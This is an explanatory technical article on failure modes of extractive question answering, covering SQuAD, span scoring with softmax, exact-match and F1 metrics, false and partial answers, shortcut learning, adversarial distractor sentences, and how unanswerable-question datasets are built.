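# Failure modes of extractive question answering: unanswerable questions and partial answers

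## What extractive question answering is and where it goes wrong

Extractive question answering is the task of answering a question by copying a stretch of text from a document. This makes an answer easy to check, since anyone can find it in the document, and prevents the system from inventing wording, but the answer can still be wrong. Systems commonly try to answer a question whose answer is not in the document, or return only part of the right answer.

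The system answers questions from a text called the *passage*. Suppose the passage defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity", and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The answer is "gravity", but to find it a person has to see that "under" introduces a cause here rather than a place.

Software first cuts the passage into *tokens*, which are words, punctuation marks or, in most current models, fragments of words. A *span* is an unbroken run of tokens, identified by the positions of its first and last tokens. "Gravity" is a span, and so is "water vapor that falls", but "condensation" and "gravity" together are not, because the words between them are left out. The thirteen words quoted above contain 91 spans. A passage of 150 tokens contains 11,325, and usually only a handful of them would answer the question.

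The *reader* is the model that takes a question and a passage and returns a span. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021), a course handout, tells students to imagine that the model has a highlighter. Most readers contain a neural encoder, a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) combines the question and the passage into a single sequence and produces one vector for each token. The network processes both texts together, so the vector for "gravity" depends on the question as well as on the neighbouring words. The reader uses these vectors to choose its span.

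### SQuAD and its guarantee

The precipitation example comes from *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which made span selection the standard form of the task. Earlier collections were either small but carefully made, such as one with 2,640 multiple-choice questions, or large but artificial, generated by software that blanked out words in existing text. For SQuAD, crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, wrote up to five questions on each paragraph, and highlighted the shortest span that answered each question. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs, on which a program could grade any system by comparing strings. Free-form answers are much harder to grade this way.

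The procedure also required workers to highlight an answer for every question they wrote, so almost every question had an answer in its passage. Other workers later answered the development and test questions, and 2.6% of these were marked unanswerable by at least one worker. Because the question writers always supplied an answer, SQuAD's training data had no examples in which the correct response was to return nothing, and the test never penalised a reader for always returning an answer.

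Scores still rose quickly. Stanford's leaderboard for version 1.1 of the dataset lists human performance at 91.2 on the F1 measure explained below. A group of BERT models reached 93.2 in October 2018, and the best entry, from July 2021, scored 95.7. These results show real success at finding an answer that is known to be in the passage.

### One false answer, one partial answer

SQuAD 2.0 followed in 2018, adding more than 50,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote to be unanswerable from the accompanying paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives the example "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", written for a paragraph about the Endangered Species Act. The paragraph lists related laws, including a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940.

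The treaty's name does not appear in the paragraph, but "Bald Eagle Protection Act" appears a few words after "1937 treaty". It is the name of a legal measure, but not of the treaty. A span like this, which is of the right type but is not the answer, is a *plausible answer*. For both systems and people, roughly half of the wrong answers to such questions exactly matched the crowdworkers' plausible answers.

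A question is *unanswerable* if the given passage does not support an answer, even if another document does, because the system can only copy from the given passage. The correct response is to *abstain*, which means returning "no answer" instead of a span. If the system returns a span anyway, it gives a false answer. Abstaining when the passage does contain the answer is called over-abstention.

A *partial answer* is a prediction that contains some of the correct answer and leaves out the rest. Partial answers arise on questions that the passage can answer. In *Answer Span Correction in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Gangi Reddy, Sultan and colleagues (2020) examined a reader that was strong for its time on Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs Google users' questions with Wikipedia pages. One user had asked who won the second season of the dance show King of Dance. A human annotator marked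 "LAAB Crew From Team Sherif" as the reference answer, but the reader returned only "LAAB Crew". That answer is true and would satisfy many users, but anyone who wanted to know whose team had won would have to go back to the page.

### Exact match and token F1

The field mostly uses two scores, and both are computed after cleaning up the text. The official SQuAD 2.0 evaluation script, in the copy hosted by Hugging Face, lowercases the prediction and reference, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and splits what remains at spaces. A token in scoring is therefore an ordinary word, even if the reader model splits words into smaller pieces internally.

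*Exact match* (EM) is 1 if the two cleaned strings are identical and 0 if they differ. *Token F1* gives credit for overlap. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the prediction. Recall is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"LAAB Crew" has two words, and both occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1. The reference has five words, so recall is 2/5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.57, and EM is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best score. It then averages over all questions and multiplies by 100. Because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, a reader that returns the whole passage can't get a high score, since its precision would be tiny despite perfect recall.

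EM penalizes differences in answer boundaries that often do not matter. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared people's answers with one another and found that most mismatches were like "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which has an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 is more forgiving, but it counts words regardless of which ones carry the answer.

Neither formula works when the passage contains no answer to compare with, so SQuAD 2.0 has a separate rule. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0, for both EM and F1, so "Bald Eagle Protection Act" scores the same as a random string. Abstaining on an answerable question also scores 0. A program that abstains on every question gets 48.9 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, because 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable.

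The script implements the rule by setting the reference for an unanswerable question to an empty string. If someone reuses the code on other data and the correct answer is just the letter "A", as it might be for a blood group, the clean-up deletes it as an article. The reference is then empty too, so abstaining earns full marks.

### Three sources of partial answers

Partial answers come from missing list items, missing passages, and spans that start or end in the wrong place. Each cause needs a different fix.

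The simplest case is a badly cut span. The whole answer is in one continuous stretch of text, but the reader puts one or both boundaries in the wrong place, so moving them would fix the answer. "LAAB Crew" has one wrong boundary. Both were wrong when the reader that Gangi Reddy and colleagues studied was asked for the most likely cause of algal blooms. It started its span too early, with "Freshwater algal blooms are the result of", and stopped too early, after "nutrients", leaving out "particularly some phosphates".

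Missing list items are harder. When asked what pasta goes in Italian wedding soup, the same reader returned only "acini di pepe", from a list that also had cavatelli, pastina and orzo. That list was unbroken, so a longer span would have covered it. Often, though, other text separates the items, and the correct response is a *multi-span answer*, made of two or more separate spans. A reader that can return only one span must either leave out items or include the text between them.

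The counts suggest that this is no rare corner of the problem. On the Natural Questions development set, which has 3,456 answerable questions, 587 of the reader's predictions overlapped with the reference without matching it, about one in six. In 194 of those the reference had several spans, so no choice of boundaries could have produced a full match. In another 191 the prediction was a fragment of a single-span reference. (In 165 the reader had the whole answer and returned too much around it, which is a fault of a different sort.)

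An extractive system can fail because its reader never receives the passage that contains the answer. SQuAD supplied one paragraph per question and guaranteed that it was the right one, but a working system has to search for passages, and the search can miss them. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a question answering system over research papers in computational linguistics. One of its test queries, which a language model wrote from a section of a 1991 paper, asks in its full form for the three conditions under which a parsing procedure counts two sequences as equivalent. The search returned five excerpts from four other papers. Annotators judged two of the excerpts relevant, but even a perfect reader that copied every useful sentence from those two would probably not have found the three conditions.

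The two errors overlap when the reader is given only retrieved passages. If those passages contain only part of the answer, a partial answer is the best any reader can give. If they contain none of it, the question is unanswerable from those passages and the reader should abstain, even though the answer is elsewhere in the collection.

### Where systems extract text today

Search products still use dedicated readers. Microsoft's *Return a semantic answer in Azure AI Search* describes a feature in which a reading comprehension model picks verbatim text from a customer's documents when its confidence is high enough. It can return up to ten answers, or abstain by returning an empty list if it finds none.

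Recski and colleagues also found that a small specialised model can compete with large language models. Their 150-million-parameter classifier labels each token as evidence or not, so it can return several spans. It reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, against 48.7 for the best of the four large language models they tried. The margin deserves little weight, because the comparison used only 20 queries and 100 excerpts and included none of the leading commercial models. The paper's subtitle calls the answers "hallucination-free", which is fair only in the sense that the system cannot invent wording. Verbatim text can still be the wrong answer, as "Bald Eagle Protection Act" was.

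Developers increasingly prompt general-purpose language models to do extraction. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide to its Claude models, recommends that for long documents the model first copy word-for-word quotes, and that it state "No relevant quotes found" if there are none. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a related feature that attaches the supporting source text to each claim, along with its character positions for plain text files. The smallest unit it cites is normally a sentence, which keeps a citation from breaking off in the middle of a name, but the citation may still omit a second sentence that the answer needs.

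Both errors persist in this newer setting. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested 13 language models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 614 questions about radiology reports. The models were told to return the exact, minimal verbatim span or mark the question unanswerable. Physicians had written the questions without seeing the text of the reports, and 154 of the questions had no answer there.

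With no worked examples in the prompt, the models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of those 154 questions, which is their *false-answer rate*. Their *over-abstention rate*, the share of answerable questions on which they abstained, was between 5.7% and 20.2%. A false answer here gives a clinician a finding that the report does not support, and an over-abstention sends the clinician back to the full text. Only 1.9% of all responses were spans that missed the reference altogether. Far more often, the models found roughly the right place but returned a span with different boundaries.

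## How a reader chooses its span and why it always finds one

A BERT-style reader scores every permitted span in the passage and returns the one with the highest score. It has no step that checks whether the passage supports an answer, and some span always scores highest, so it returns a span even when the question is unanswerable.

### Start scores, end scores and the winning span

After the encoder produces a vector for each token, the reader scores each token as a possible start or end of the answer. Devlin and colleagues added a start vector and an end vector to BERT for this purpose and trained them with the rest of the network. To get a token's start score, the reader takes the dot product of the start vector and the token's vector, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product with the end vector gives the end score. In the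 smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 entries, so this step adds only 1,536 numbers to a network of 110 million.

A function called *softmax* then turns the start scores into probabilities. If s(i) is the start score of token i and the passage has n tokens, the probability that token i starts the answer is

P(i) = e^s(i) / (e^s(1) + e^s(2) + … + e^s(n))

The same formula, applied to the end scores, gives the probability that each token ends the answer.

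Take the question about the name of the 1937 treaty, and shrink the passage to the four words "Bald Eagle Protection Act" to keep the arithmetic short. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| | Bald | Eagle | Protection | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start score | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start probability | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| End score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| End probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

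A span's score is the start score of its first token plus the end score of its last. Four possible starts and four possible ends make 16 pairs, and the reader discards the six in which the end comes before the start. Among the other ten, the full phrase scores 2 + 2 = 4, "Bald" alone scores 2, and "Eagle Protection" scores 0. The reader returns the full phrase, although it is not the name of any treaty.

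The training data gives the correct span for each question. The reader's error, or *loss*, is −ln(probability of the correct start) − ln(probability of the correct end). If the four-word phrase were the right answer, the loss would be −ln 0.71 − ln 0.71, or about 0.68. Training adjusts the network's numbers step by step to reduce this loss.

Many readers also limit the length of a span. The rule that Devlin and colleagues describe only requires that the end not precede the start, so a span could run from the first sentence of a passage to the last. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, allowed at most 17 tokens on SQuAD and 8 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions paired with web documents. A limit rules out long spans that score highest because the best start and the best end belong to different candidate answers, but it also excludes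 some correct answers. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, gave one simple reader a ten-word limit, which by itself capped its possible accuracy at about 95% on SQuAD and 87% on NewsQA, a collection of questions about CNN news stories.

None of these steps can produce an empty result. If the question asks for the name of a treaty and the passage is a recipe, the reader still returns some words from the recipe. Even if every token had the same score, the software would break the tie and return a span.

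### Answers that no span can express

A passage of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 spans, and the reader can output only these. The paragraph about the Endangered Species Act illustrates what they leave out. It lists the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, the 1937 whale treaty, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940.

Suppose someone asks which two acts the paragraph lists. The treaty is listed between them, so the shortest span that covers both acts is 23 words long and includes the treaty. A reader with Clark and Gardner's limit of 17 tokens could not return that span. The answer to "Did the treaty protect gray whales?" is "yes", which the reader can't copy from the list. If someone asks how many years passed between the treaty and the 1940 act, the answer is three. The reader can copy "1937" or "1940", but it can't subtract one from the other.

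"No answer" is missing from the outputs too, so a developer cannot train this reader on unanswerable questions without first changing the rule. The loss requires a correct first token and a correct last token, and an unanswerable question has neither. Readers built for SQuAD 2.0 therefore have an additional "no answer" candidate with its own score.

### Why high confidence is not evidence of support

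The 0.71 for "Bald" looks like a measure of how well the passage supports that start. In fact it only compares "Bald" with the other three tokens. If all four start scores drop by 5, from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (−3, −5, −5, −5), the first token gets the same probability:

e^2 / (e^2 + 3e^0) = 7.389 / 10.389 = 0.71

e^−3 / (e^−3 + 3e^−5) = 0.0498 / 0.0700 = 0.71

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, because adding a constant c to every score multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by e^c, which cancels. A passage with only poor candidates, one slightly better than the rest, can therefore produce the same probability as a passage that states the answer. The probability also depends on the number of candidates. In a passage of 150 tokens, a token that scores 2 points higher than all the others gets a probability of only 0.05.

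A developer can't rely on low raw scores, before softmax, as a sign that a passage lacks an answer, because training doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores. If the end scores in the example also drop by 5, the score of the full phrase falls from 4 to −6, but the loss stays at 0.68 because it depends only on the probabilities, which don't change. Nothing in training pushes the scores higher for passages that contain an answer than for passages that don't.

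Clark and Gardner met this problem when they applied a reader to whole documents. The reader processed each paragraph separately, and the system returned the span with the highest raw score in any of them. They suggested two reasons why the raw scores were unreliable. First, the free constant can make all the scores in one paragraph higher than all the scores in another without changing the training loss. Second, a reader trained only on paragraphs with answers may rely too heavily on patterns that work only when a paragraph is known to contain an answer.

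Their examples from SQuAD fit the second reason well. For "Who was Warsz?", one paragraph had the correct answer, "nobleman", but the reader gave higher confidence to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw. For a question about the number of tree species in the rainforest, it ranked "1,160,000", an area in square miles, above the correct "1,100". In both cases the wrong span had the right type, a person or a number, and came from text on a related subject.

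The effect on accuracy depended on the dataset. Given only the correct SQuAD paragraph, the reader scored 80.8 F1. When it searched an entire article, its performance began to fall once it processed more than two paragraphs. On the web version of TriviaQA, the same kind of reader improved as it processed more text, so raw scores do carry some information. Clark and Gardner suspected that SQuAD's shorter paragraphs had given the reader less training in ignoring irrelevant text.

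They tried four changes to training, each of which included paragraphs without an answer. One replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each token's score into a probability without reference to the other tokens. This removes the free constant but lowered F1 on ordinary SQuAD from 80.8 to 79.1. Applying a single softmax across several paragraphs gave the best results on whole SQuAD articles. Two other changes left the free constant in place and helped less on whole articles, which suggests that both proposed reasons contributed to the problem.

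### What a guaranteed answer rewards

Every training question in SQuAD 1.1 had an answer in its passage. If a question began with "when" and the passage contained exactly one date, that date therefore had to be the answer. A reader could get such a question right by finding a span of the right type, without checking whether the passage supported it as the answer.

Weissenborn and colleagues described this strategy as a heuristic of choosing a span that has the type the question asks for and is close to words from the question. One of their examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage mentions building activity in palaces and churches, and later lists examples with years in brackets. A person would connect the two sentences, but the heuristic only takes the years beside the church's name, "1688-1692", which is the correct answer.

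Readers were built around the heuristic to test how well it would perform. One used little more than answer types and the number of question words near each span, and reached 56.2 F1 on SQuAD's development set. A recurrent network, which encodes a text word by word, reached 58.2. Adding a single feature to the network, a mark on every passage word that also occurred in the question, raised its score to 71.8.

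Part of that jump occurred because, without the mark, the network encoded the passage with no information about the question, so almost any hint would have helped. But the finished reader, FastQA, scored 77.1 on the test set, close to the 77.9 of the best rival single system on the leaderboard at the end of 2016. It did so without the elaborate word-by-word comparison of question and passage that most of its rivals used.

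Researchers found more direct evidence by checking answers manually. The heuristic covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and they attributed 35 of 55 errors to its plain application. In one error, FastQA was asked which religion the Yuan dynasty had discouraged to support Buddhism, and it returned "Tibetan", from a phrase about Tibetan Buddhism flourishing, instead of "Taoism". These samples are small, and a reader may reach an answer another way even if the heuristic would also have found it.

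Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, designed a test in which word matching and correct reading lead to different answers. They ended a SQuAD passage with a new sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. A program first altered the question, replacing some words with antonyms and swapping names and numbers for similar ones. For example, it changed "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" to ask about an NBC division and foreign distribution. The program then picked a false answer of the same type as the real one and combined it with the altered question to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

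Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and a second group removed any sentence that was still ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer. This left up to five sentences for each question. The main version of the test, AddSent, ran the reader on each one and kept the sentence that produced the worst answer.

Across 1,000 questions, the average F1 of 16 published readers fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Choosing the worst sentence exaggerates the effect somewhat, since the readers averaged 46.6 with one sentence picked at random. The random sentence lowered people's score only slightly, from 92.6 to 89.2.

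Jia and Liang also looked at the questions that four of the readers had answered correctly before the extra sentence was added and incorrectly afterward. In 96.6% of these cases, the new answer came from the added sentence. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the reader BiDAF correctly returned "John Elway". After the researchers added a sentence about the jersey number that Jeff Dean wore in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF returned "Jeff Dean".

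BiDAF tended to keep the correct answer when the sentence containing it closely matched the question, which also points to word matching. In 41.5% of the questions it continued to get right, some run of four words from the question appeared verbatim in the original passage, compared with 21.0% of the questions on which it failed.

All these passages still contained the right answer, so the test did not measure how readers handle unanswerable questions. But it helps explain why they give false answers to such questions. The added sentence contains a plausible but wrong answer, and readers often chose it even when the right answer was a few lines away. In a passage without the right answer, the plausible one has less competition. AddSent is nearly a decade old but still in use, for example in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026).

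Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened the question without changing the passage. They estimated how much each word of the question contributed to the reader's confidence, deleted one of the least important words, and repeated this for as long as the reader returned exactly the same span. This reduced SQuAD questions to an average of 2.27 words.

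When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the reader answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. But on a sample of 200 questions that the reader had answered correctly, human F1 fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with the shortened ones.

In another example, the passage said where the Panthers and the Broncos had each practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos", which made the question unanswerable because it no longer specified a team. Yet the reader's start probability rose from 0.90 to 0.92, and its end probability fell only from 0.89 to 0.88.

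The procedure shows that a reader's confidence can stay high after a question loses everything that made it answerable. It does not prove that readers ignore most of a complete question, because it searches for deletions that leave the answer unchanged. Overfitting, where too much training makes a network overconfident, doesn't seem to be the cause, because Feng and colleagues found much the same behaviour in copies of the reader saved earlier in training.

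### How readers acquire shortcuts

Later researchers called such strategies *shortcuts* and studied how training produces them. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, built two versions of thousands of SQuAD questions. In the main set, they reworded each question by machine-translating it from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English, so that it shared few words with the answer sentence. The hard version left the rest of the passage unchanged, including other names or dates that could be mistaken for the answer. The easy version removed the sentences containing those names or dates, so that a model could find the answer by its type alone.

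BiDAF scored 69 F1 on hard test questions when it was trained only on hard questions, and 55 when 90% of its training questions were easy. BERT scored higher overall but showed the same decline. One question asked when Luther graduated, and the passage gave 1501 as the year he entered university and 1506 as the year he received his master's degree. BiDAF answered 1506 when it was trained only on hard questions. When more than 70% of the training questions were easy, it learned to answer with a date but not to pick the correct one.

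Lai and colleagues explain this by the order in which a network learns. BERT needed about 250 training steps to reach 90 F1 on the easy questions and 350 on the hard ones, so in a mixed set it learns the shortcut first. If the shortcut already answers nine questions out of ten, the remaining errors are too few to make the network learn anything more sophisticated. Some of the drop from 69 to 55 may have a simpler cause, since a reader whose training set is 90% easy is also trained on only a tenth as many hard questions.

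Readers also learn cues that have nothing to do with meaning. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on questions that any of three shortcuts could solve: the answer was in the first sentence, it was in the sentence most similar to the question, and it was the only name of its type in the passage. They then tested the models on questions where only one of the shortcuts still worked. Both models did best when the answer was in the first sentence, which means position was the easiest cue to learn.

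Shinoda and colleagues next asked whether better-balanced training data would solve the problem. They trained BERT on sets of 5,000 questions and varied the share on which a given shortcut failed. For the position shortcut, a share of 70% was enough to make BERT equally good at questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it failed. For word matching and type matching, a gap remained at almost every proportion, and they concluded that rebalancing would not be enough. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because a passage with several dates is harder than a passage with one date for any reader, so some gap would remain even for a reader that used no shortcut.

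*Look to the Right* (2022) reports that BERT scored 87.9 on questions that shared words with the passage and 67.1 on questions that shared none. The same caution applies here, because questions without shared words may be more difficult.

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) covers five shortcuts, among them a preference for answers of a particular length and for the first name in the passage that fits a question word such as "who" or "where". A developer can check for several of these without access to the model's internals by comparing its scores on test questions where the shortcut gives the right answer with its scores on questions where it doesn't.

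### Changing the rule and changing the data

The output rule and the training data cause different faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. If a developer gives a reader a "no answer" candidate but trains the reader only on answerable questions, that candidate is wrong in every training example. Training therefore keeps lowering its score, and the reader will almost never abstain. If the developer instead collects excellent training data but keeps the original output rule, the reader may become very good at ranking spans, but it will still return the top-ranked span when none of them is an answer.

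Feng and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the reader's training while keeping the old rule. They continued to train it on ordinary questions, and also rewarded it for spreading its probability widely when it received a cut-down question. Its accuracy on complete questions was 77.4 before this training and 78.0 after. The shortest question that preserved an answer grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on average. For the question about Tesla and Astor's money, it became "spend Astor money on?", which a person can understand, and the reader's confidence was lower, at 0.52. The reader still returned a span, because lower confidence is useful only if the system has a rule for acting on it.

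The kind of training example also matters. When Feng and colleagues used questions cut at random to the same lengths, the improvement disappeared. Jia and Liang saw a similar result when they retrained BiDAF on passages with machine-made distracting sentences. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, with hardly any loss on ordinary questions. But when they used a different set of false answers and put the extra sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end, the retrained reader scored only 39.2, against 34.3 for a reader without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few familiar names.

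Training a reader on unanswerable questions and letting it return "no answer" has a more complicated benefit. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) trained three language models on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, and then attacked them with misleading text. The models trained on SQuAD 2.0 looked no more robust at first, but further analysis revealed a "hidden robustness" that the researchers could turn into better scores. They also devised a new attack that exploited shortcuts the models had learned from quirks of SQuAD 2.0.

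Misleading text also harms large language models, which suggests that the span rule is not the only source of trouble. These models write their answers freely, so they can reply "yes", list several items or decline to answer. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 lost 14 points of F1 when the researchers added four misleading paragraphs to questions that require several facts. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but *Sieve and Sage* (2026) also reports a drop. In that study, a language model with no special protection answered 35.1% of a set of medical questions correctly, and 22.8% after the researchers added passages that conflicted with the right answer.

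Neither result proves that language models match words and types the way BiDAF did, and a conflicting passage might mislead a careful person too. The radiology test by Sinha and McDonald is more relevant, because the models were allowed to abstain and all of them still gave false answers.

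## Collecting unanswerable questions for training and testing

Training a reader to abstain requires examples of unanswerable questions, and developers need more of them to measure how often the reader answers when it should abstain. Developers can pair a question with the wrong passage, use rules to turn an answerable question into an unanswerable one, pay people to write unanswerable questions about a passage, or collect questions from people who have not seen the passage. Each method leaves patterns in the data that a reader can learn instead of checking whether the passage supports an answer.

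### Pairing questions with the wrong passage

The easiest way to create an unanswerable question is to pair an existing question with a random passage. The passage is usually about a different subject, so a reader can reject the question because the two texts have hardly any words in common. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models correctly refused to answer in 95.0% of cases with a random context. Across all five kinds of unanswerable context in the study, including random ones, they correctly refused in 81.9% of cases.

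A passage on the same subject is harder to reject. Clark and Gardner paired SQuAD questions with other paragraphs from the same article, choosing those that shared distinctive words with the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that many of these paragraphs were still not very relevant, because one article offers few to choose from. The paragraph may also lack a span of the right type. If the question asks for a company and the passage mentions none, a reader can abstain for that reason alone. In one older dataset of automatic pairs, 65% of the unanswerable examples had no plausible answer. Automatic pairing can also mislabel questions as unanswerable when the new paragraph contains the answer in other words.

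Some researchers remove the passage. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares models trained on a dataset's own unanswerable questions with models trained on the same questions with the passage removed. The second kind of model could learn to abstain only when there is no passage, which is of little use in a product that always supplies one.

### Editing questions by rule

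Jia and Liang's program edits questions by replacing words with antonyms and swapping names and numbers. It also produces unanswerable questions if the developer leaves the passage unchanged. Each edited question stays on the passage's subject, and the original answer still looks plausible. But every question comes from one of a few kinds of edit, which a model can learn to recognise.

Some edits leave the question answerable. In *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023) give an example in which their program changed "Chopin's father married who?" to "Chopin's mother married who?" The passage names both spouses, so it answers both questions. Another edit produced a question about when the game Twilight Princess came out in Japan. According to the passage, the game launched in North America in November 2006 and in Japan a month later,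 so a person can work out the date even though no span contains it.

### SQuAD 2.0: questions written against the passage

People can write more varied questions than a program with two or three rules. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write 53,775 unanswerable questions about paragraphs from the original dataset. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer, so that a reader could not reject the question just because it shared too few words with the paragraph or because the paragraph contained nothing of the type it asked for.

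Workers saw the existing answerable questions for each paragraph and could adapt them. An example in the instructions took a question about what decentralization is according to the United Nations Development Programme and replaced the agency with "the local government", which the paragraph mentions but does not quote. Workers then highlighted the plausible answer. The researchers recommended spending seven minutes on each paragraph. They discarded the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, because workers who misunderstood the task tended to give up early.

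The training set has 86,821 answerable questions and 43,498 unanswerable ones, a ratio of two to one. The development and test sets have about equal numbers of each, so models are tested on a higher proportion of unanswerable questions than they were trained on.

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions from the development set and sorted them into six types, with a remainder that had answers after all:

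| Type | Content of the passage | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Hospital pharmacies decided to outsource risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" | 9% |
| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" | 20% |
| Entity swap | A sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report | Asks what rise in sea level the "fourth assessment report" projected | 21% |
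| Mutual exclusion | BSkyB waived a charge for customers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee and returned | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" | 4% |
| Other neutral | Researchers identified *Y. pestis* as the cause of the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" | 24% |
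| Answerable | | | 7% |

Entity swaps and antonyms, which a program can produce, make up 41% of the sample. Most of the other questions have to be written by someone who understands the passage. To write the BSkyB question, for example, a worker had to notice that the offer had a condition and then ask for an offer without one.

To test whether the human effort was worthwhile, the researchers trained and tested three models on SQuAD 2.0 and on two alternatives that required less of it. One paired ordinary SQuAD questions with wrong paragraphs, following Clark and Gardner, and the other added questions edited by Jia and Liang's rules. The best model F1 was 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.0, compared with 83.0 with the wrong paragraphs and 89.6 with the edited questions.

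The edited questions were the easiest, even though they are relevant and usually come with a plausible answer. This suggests that the readers had learned to recognise the edits. Because the researchers trained and tested each reader on a single kind of question, the comparison measures how predictable each kind is, not which makes the best training data. Later readers have scored far higher on SQuAD 2.0.

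The plausible answers worked as intended. They exactly matched 48.6% to 55.0% of the three readers' false answers, and 46.4% of people's.

### Cues and wrong labels in SQuAD 2.0

Crowdworkers often wrote unanswerable questions by adding a negative word. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, as are 89% of those containing "never". The study also negated answerable questions and measured how often models still returned the original answer. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so 2% of the time, while models trained on other datasets did so between 48% and 94% of the time. The SQuAD 2.0 model may understand negation, or it may simply abstain whenever a question contains "n't", which would produce the same result.

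Tran and colleagues found evidence of a second cue. They took an answerable question and added to its passage a sentence that closely resembled the question but contradicted it by inserting "not" before an adjective. Readers trained on SQuAD 2.0 then often abstained, although the passage still contained the answer. The researchers concluded that these readers find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and decide from that sentence alone whether to answer.

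Some of the labels are wrong, and estimates of how many vary. Rajpurkar and colleagues' 7% comes from 100 questions, so the true share could be about 3% to 14%. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, judged 10.9% of 230 questions answerable. Gautam and colleagues used three annotators, whose ratings of 100 of the crowdworkers' questions imply 17%. Part of the variation must come from the judges, who can disagree about how much a reader may infer before an answer no longer counts as supported.

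Wrong labels limit what the dataset can measure. If the 7% estimate is right, about 416 of the 5,945 development-set questions labeled unanswerable have answers, and a perfect reader would have a measured false-answer rate of 7%. A reader with a rate well below that has probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

### Questions from people who have not seen the passage

People wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 after reading the paragraph, with the aim of misleading a machine. Most users ask because they don't know the answer, and the text they get may not contain it. Natural Questions uses Google searches from such users. For each search, an annotator marked the paragraph that answered it, along with a short answer if there was one, or marked the question unanswerable.

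*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi et al., 2020) collected questions in 11 languages by showing people the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and having them ask something they wanted to know that the snippet did not answer. For instance, someone who saw "Apple is a fruit" might ask which disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers ran each question through Google, took the top Wikipedia page, and had annotators search it for an answer. The page did not answer 46% to 82% of the questions, depending on the language.

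In the training data, 50.1% of Natural Questions and 59.9% of TyDi QA questions are unanswerable, compared with 33.4% in SQuAD 2.0. Clark and colleagues argue that people who write questions without seeing the answer are less likely to repeat its wording, which makes words shared between the question and the passage a weaker cue to the answer.

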